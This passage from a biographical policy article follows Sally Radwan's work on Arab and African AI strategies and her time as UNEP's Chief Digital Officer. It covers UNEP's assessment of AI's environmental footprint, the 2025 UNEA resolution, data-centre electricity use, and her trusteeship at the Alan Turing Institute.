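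Her second claim is harder to test. UNESCO's report on the 2021 negotiations shows no sign of an African or Arab bloc. Morocco is the only African or Arab state with a recorded objection, and it sided with Poland on a point about constitutions. But the report mostly records disagreements, so a bloc that was satisfied with the text might not appear in it. The African group had also barely begun its work.

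By 2024 the African Union was doing roughly what Radwan had proposed. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then head of its Commission, told ministers that the continental strategy would serve as an "advocacy" instrument in talks on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. The compact, which UN members adopted that September, included the plan for the scientific panel. It is unclear whether the common African position changed anything in the compact.

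Yilma and Wodajo criticize this use of the strategy because a strategy written mainly to influence talks at the UN may do little to govern AI at home. In 2025 they knew of only two African countries with AI bills, Ethiopia and Morocco, and Morocco had not had a strategy first. They warn that Africa will settle for less than other regions unless governments follow their strategies with real rules and institutions. The warning seems right, but it seems too early to conclude that the strategies have failed, since the European Union published its first AI strategy in 2018 and did not pass its AI Act until 2024.

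The Arab states have a similar problem. Their abilities in AI are "highly uneven", according to a policy brief from the College of Europe, and those that lack skills and research capacity could come to depend on a few foreign suppliers. In 2019 Radwan gave the countries' different requirements as a reason for speaking together. That makes sense in a negotiation, where small states can pool their influence, but each state must then carry out the shared strategy itself, and poorer states may still lack the staff to do so.

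Since then, the Arab League has mostly created more institutions. In January 2026 its communications ministers agreed to create a permanent committee on AI and emerging technologies, with six working groups. Egypt won the chair of the AI governance group that July, according to Egypt Independent's *Egypt wins chairmanship of AI governance, quantum computing working groups* (2026). One of its tasks is to work out how to implement the Arab ethics charter, which the League had approved a year earlier.

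## Chief Digital Officer at the UN Environment Programme

Radwan moved from the Egyptian ministry to UNEP, which is based in Nairobi, between late March 2022 and August 2023. By August 2023, her ITU biography listed her as Chief Digital Officer. She told a United Nations interviewer that she had "only started last month", but the interview is undated.

In the same interview she said she had joined because working with UN organisations on Egypt's AI strategy had made her "a believer in the multilateral process", and because she thought her years in business would help her form partnerships. Her grade is D1, the lower of the UN's two director grades, according to UNEP's staff page.

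In her March 2024 slides for ITU, Radwan divides UNEP's digital work into using digital tools on environmental problems and limiting the environmental damage that digital technology does. These aims can conflict, since every new AI tool for protecting nature also needs electricity and hardware. Her office builds data platforms, trains people and tests prototypes. It also tries to influence policy on AI and on digital product passports, which are electronic records of what a product is made of and how to repair or recycle it. The Chief Digital Officer leads the agency's work on AI, according to UNEP's web page *AI Solutions for the Environment*.

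UNEP launched its best-known AI tool, a methane observatory, in 2021, before Radwan's appointment. The observatory looks for unusual methane plumes, for example from oil and gas sites, and warns the government concerned, but the warning only helps if the government acts on it.

### The World Environment Situation Room

The World Environment Situation Room is a platform meant to bring together environmental data from many organisations. In *AI and the environment*, a February 2025 interview with UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe, Radwan gave the example of working out how floods in India could affect the world's rice supply. The platform would presumably have to match flood maps with maps of rice fields, estimate the lost harvest and use trade data to trace the effects.

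The slides describe the platform as "a work in progress". Planned features included country profiles, scenarios that trace how one environmental change causes another, and a tool that turns a question in ordinary language into a chart or report. In early 2025 Radwan described the platform as still in development. In a submission to a UN commission, UNEP reported that in 2025 it had worked on the platform's architecture and data policy and tested prototypes, and that it planned a revamp.

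A test version from September 2025, UNEP's *Browse by Topic*, had menus for countries, statistics, maps and publications. The UNEP website still listed the platform in July 2026, but there is no evidence that it could yet answer a question like the one about rice.

Radwan told UNRIC that two organisations with biodiversity data often cannot combine it automatically because they collect and store it differently. There is also no equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to say which dataset is reliable. UNEP's response is a Global Environmental Data Strategy, which its governing body, the UN Environment Assembly, had asked it to produce by 2025. The strategy covers data quality, common formats, governance and access. UNEP planned to present it to the Assembly in December 2025, but none of the 11 resolutions and three decisions that the Assembly adopted was specifically about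 it.

The March 2024 slides include a prototype chatbot called Environment GPT. In February 2025 Radwan described what seems to be the same tool as being in beta testing, yet later that year UNEP said in its submission that the agency was "exploring the development" of it. By December it was "newly available", according to UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Transparency takes center stage at UNEA-7 event on digital solutions* (2025).

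Radwan said UNEP had based the tool on existing models but trained it only on scientific reports that the agency had approved. Strictly speaking, these claims conflict, because existing language models have already been trained on a great deal of other text. Since the tool cites its sources, it may look up passages in the reports and base its answers on them. That method makes invented facts less likely and easier to catch, though the model can still get a passage wrong.

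### The 2024 issues note on AI

On 21 September 2024, UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, released a six-page note on AI's environmental effects at a meeting in New York. In *A sustainable, environmentally sound digital transformation*, Andersen (2024) told the audience that the Chief Digital Officer would present the details. No record of Radwan's presentation is available. UNEP's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) end-to-end* (2024) names the agency as its author, but the document number begins with "CDO", so Radwan's office probably produced it, though how much of it she wrote is unknown.

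The note's main argument is that governments and researchers should assess the whole life of an AI system, including the hardware. Miners dig up copper, rare earths and other metals, often polluting water and destroying habitats. Factories turn the metals into chips, which takes large amounts of very pure water. Data centres need electricity to run the chips and more water to cool them, and in most places much of the electricity comes from fossil fuels. Worn-out equipment becomes electronic waste, which may contain mercury or lead.

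The evidence for these effects varies in quality. Kariuki's *UN raises threats of technology to climate change* quotes the note at length. UNEP cited a study that estimated that one query to a large language model uses 2.9 watt-hours, compared with 0.3 for an ordinary internet search. But a single figure cannot represent all AI use, because a short answer takes far less computing than a long one, and models and chips change quickly.

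UNEP gave an estimate that AI could account for 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water demand in 2027. Andersen compared the amount to half of Britain's water use, and UNEP's article *AI has an environmental problem* (2024), published the same day, compared it to six times Denmark's. All three figures probably come from one estimate, so they do not confirm each other.

The evidence on materials is the weakest. UNEP acknowledged that there were no specific data on AI's demand for minerals, and relied on general figures for mining and electronics, such as the roughly 52% of copper mines that are in areas short of water and the mere 1% of rare earths that are recycled. UNEP linked AI's popularity to a fourfold rise in chip sales between 2001 and 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period, so most of the rise must have come from phones, computers and other electronics.

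These gaps support UNEP's first recommendation, that governments agree on standard ways to measure AI's environmental impact. UNEP also wanted them to:

- make companies disclose the direct impact of their AI products
- encourage data centres to use renewable energy and offset their emissions
- build AI policy into wider environmental rules.

The remaining recommendation was for technology companies, which UNEP asked to make their algorithms more efficient, recycle water and reuse components.

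UNEP suggested starting with the direct effects that are easiest to measure: energy, water, minerals, emissions and waste. This is practical, but it postpones measuring indirect effects, which could turn out to be larger. In its article, UNEP gave the example of self-driving cars, which might lead people to drive instead of cycling or taking the bus, a change that measurements at data centres would not capture.

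### Radwan's own views

Radwan's public statements mostly match the agency's position, but they differ in emphasis and have changed over time. In *Harnessing AI to accelerate SDGs*, a July 2024 guest post on Google's sustainability website, Radwan (2024) called AI "a catalyst for sustainable change" and described five areas where it could help, beginning with monitoring and early warnings. The optimistic side of her message suited the website of a company that builds both AI and data centres.

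Two months later, when UNEP released the note, she was more cautious. She said that much remained unknown about AI's impact, that some of the existing data were concerning, and that AI's net effect on the planet should be positive "before we deploy the technology at scale". Companies were already deploying it at scale. She also said that a lack of environmental guardrails was "no less dangerous" than a lack of other AI safeguards. This is a strong claim, since the other safeguards include those against cyberattacks and weapons, and the article does not include her reasons.

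In the February 2025 interview, she said that people were right to focus on energy but should examine everything from mining to waste. There was no agreement on what to measure, how to measure it or how much impact was acceptable. The last question is more political than technical and goes beyond the recommendations in UNEP's article. She expected reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to use much more energy per use. She also hoped people would one day see a carbon estimate for their own AI use, as they can for a flight.

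She told Bertuzzi (2025), in *Sustainable AI passes via consensus on impact measurements*, that technical standards might provide a common method, with the EU's AI Act as a first guide.

By July 2026 Radwan was describing sustainable AI as an equation, with electricity, water, minerals and electronic waste on one side and AI's economic, social and environmental benefits on the other, according to Fudan University's *Sustainable AI must balance environmental costs and societal benefits* (2026), a summary of her views from an AI conference. A system that harms the planet would have failed the test she set in 2024, but it could pass this one if it made enough money or improved enough lives. The summary is only a few sentences long, so she may have set limits that it leaves out.

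The harms and benefits in the equation also have no common unit, and the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit. Mir Matin, a co-author of a 2026 United Nations University report on AI, said in UNRIC's *UN Scientists* that some data centres are being built in regions short of water, and that the people living nearby are not necessarily the ones using the AI.

### The coalition and the UN resolution

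In February 2025 UNEP, France and ITU launched a Coalition for Sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. Radwan said its purpose was to give sustainable AI the same standing as AI security or AI ethics. By late 2025 it had over 100 partners, including 37 technology companies and 11 countries. UNEP also published advice on buying energy-efficient data-centre services. Neither the coalition nor the advice obliges companies to measure or disclose anything.

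On 12 December 2025, the UN Environment Assembly adopted a resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI systems, proposed by Kenya and co-sponsored by the EU and Armenia. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Adoption of a first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment* lists it as UNEP/EA.7/Res.9.

The resolution asks UNEP for a report on AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts. Earlier drafts had asked it to look at AI systems "across their lifecycle", the central idea of the 2024 note, but governments removed the phrase, according to a Climate Home News article that Little Bunker (2025) reposted. Kenya, Norway, Colombia and the EU supported the phrase, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates wanted it removed. The final text also omits earlier references to AI's water and energy use.

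The deletion is striking because UN members had already accepted similar language in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, agreeing to promote sustainability "across the life cycle of digital technologies". Governments were apparently more willing to accept the principle for technology in general than to have UNEP apply it to AI.

A dispute over funding nearly caused the resolution to fail. Saudi Arabia and Iran wanted rich countries to provide most of the funding for AI in poorer ones, while Britain and the EU wanted it to come from all sources. The compromise only encourages partnerships and investment.

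The Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7* describes the result as less ambitious than the EU had hoped, but says it gives UNEP "a clear mandate". That seems fair, since UNEP can still cover mining or waste in its report even though the word "lifecycle" was removed. Governments that opposed the word may object, however. The Assembly next meets in December 2027.

Radwan's only documented part in the session was at a side event on climate data on 10 December, where she presented the data strategy, the Situation Room and Environment GPT. She said that AI "requires guardrails" and that good, verifiable data mattered most. No source connects her with the negotiations on the resolution, which were the responsibility of governments.

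### Data-centre electricity since the note

Data centres' electricity use has grown much as UNEP feared. It rose by 12% a year between 2017 and 2023, about four times as fast as the world's total electricity use, according to ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2025). Only ten countries used more electricity than data centres did in 2025, according to a UN study covered in Wright's *UN chief urges AI firms to 'come clean' over environmental footprint* (2026).

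Data centres accounted for about 1.5% of the world's electricity use in 2024, and that figure was set to more than double by 2030, according to the article that Little Bunker reposted. Digital Watch's *UN warns of AI's growing environmental footprint* cites a United Nations University projection that data centres "supporting AI applications" will use up to 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030.

These totals are a better reason for concern than the note's figure for a single query. But figures for data centres include ordinary computing as well as AI, and electricity use is the easiest environmental effect to measure. In its submission on 2025, UNEP still complained that a "fragmented patchwork" of standards led to inconsistent measurements. In June 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on AI companies to "come clean" about their environmental footprint, which suggests that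 the disclosure UNEP had recommended in 2024 was still largely missing.

### The Alan Turing Institute

No announcement or date is available for Radwan's appointment as a trustee of the Alan Turing Institute. It probably came in the seven months before 16 July 2026, the date of the Fudan University biography that mentions it. The institute was advertising for at least two new trustees until 11 June 2026. She could have been appointed in that round, but five weeks would be quick for interviews, a decision and an updated biography.

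Trustees control a charity's management on behalf of the people it serves. At the Turing, they are also the company's directors, who set strategy and oversee risk and governance. The board consists of independent members and one trustee from each founding member, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Jane Hillston appointed to the Turing's Board of Trustees* (2024). Radwan is probably an independent member, as no biography links her to a founding university. The Alan Turing Institute tells applicants that the role is unpaid, takes about twenty days a year and lasts three years, with the option of another term. Trustees can therefore combine it with a full-time job.

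She joined the board at a difficult time. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, by UKRI, the British public body that funds the institute, concluded in 2026 that "significant change is needed". UKRI wanted the institute to serve Britain's needs in national resilience, security and defence, and to have a plan ready by September. These priorities are quite different from Radwan's work on development and the environment. No source describes what she has done on the board.

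The latest dated evidence for both of her posts is from July 2026. An undated Constellation Research biography, online in August 2026, also gives her UNEP title but does not mention the Turing. There is no sign that she had left either post by December 2026.
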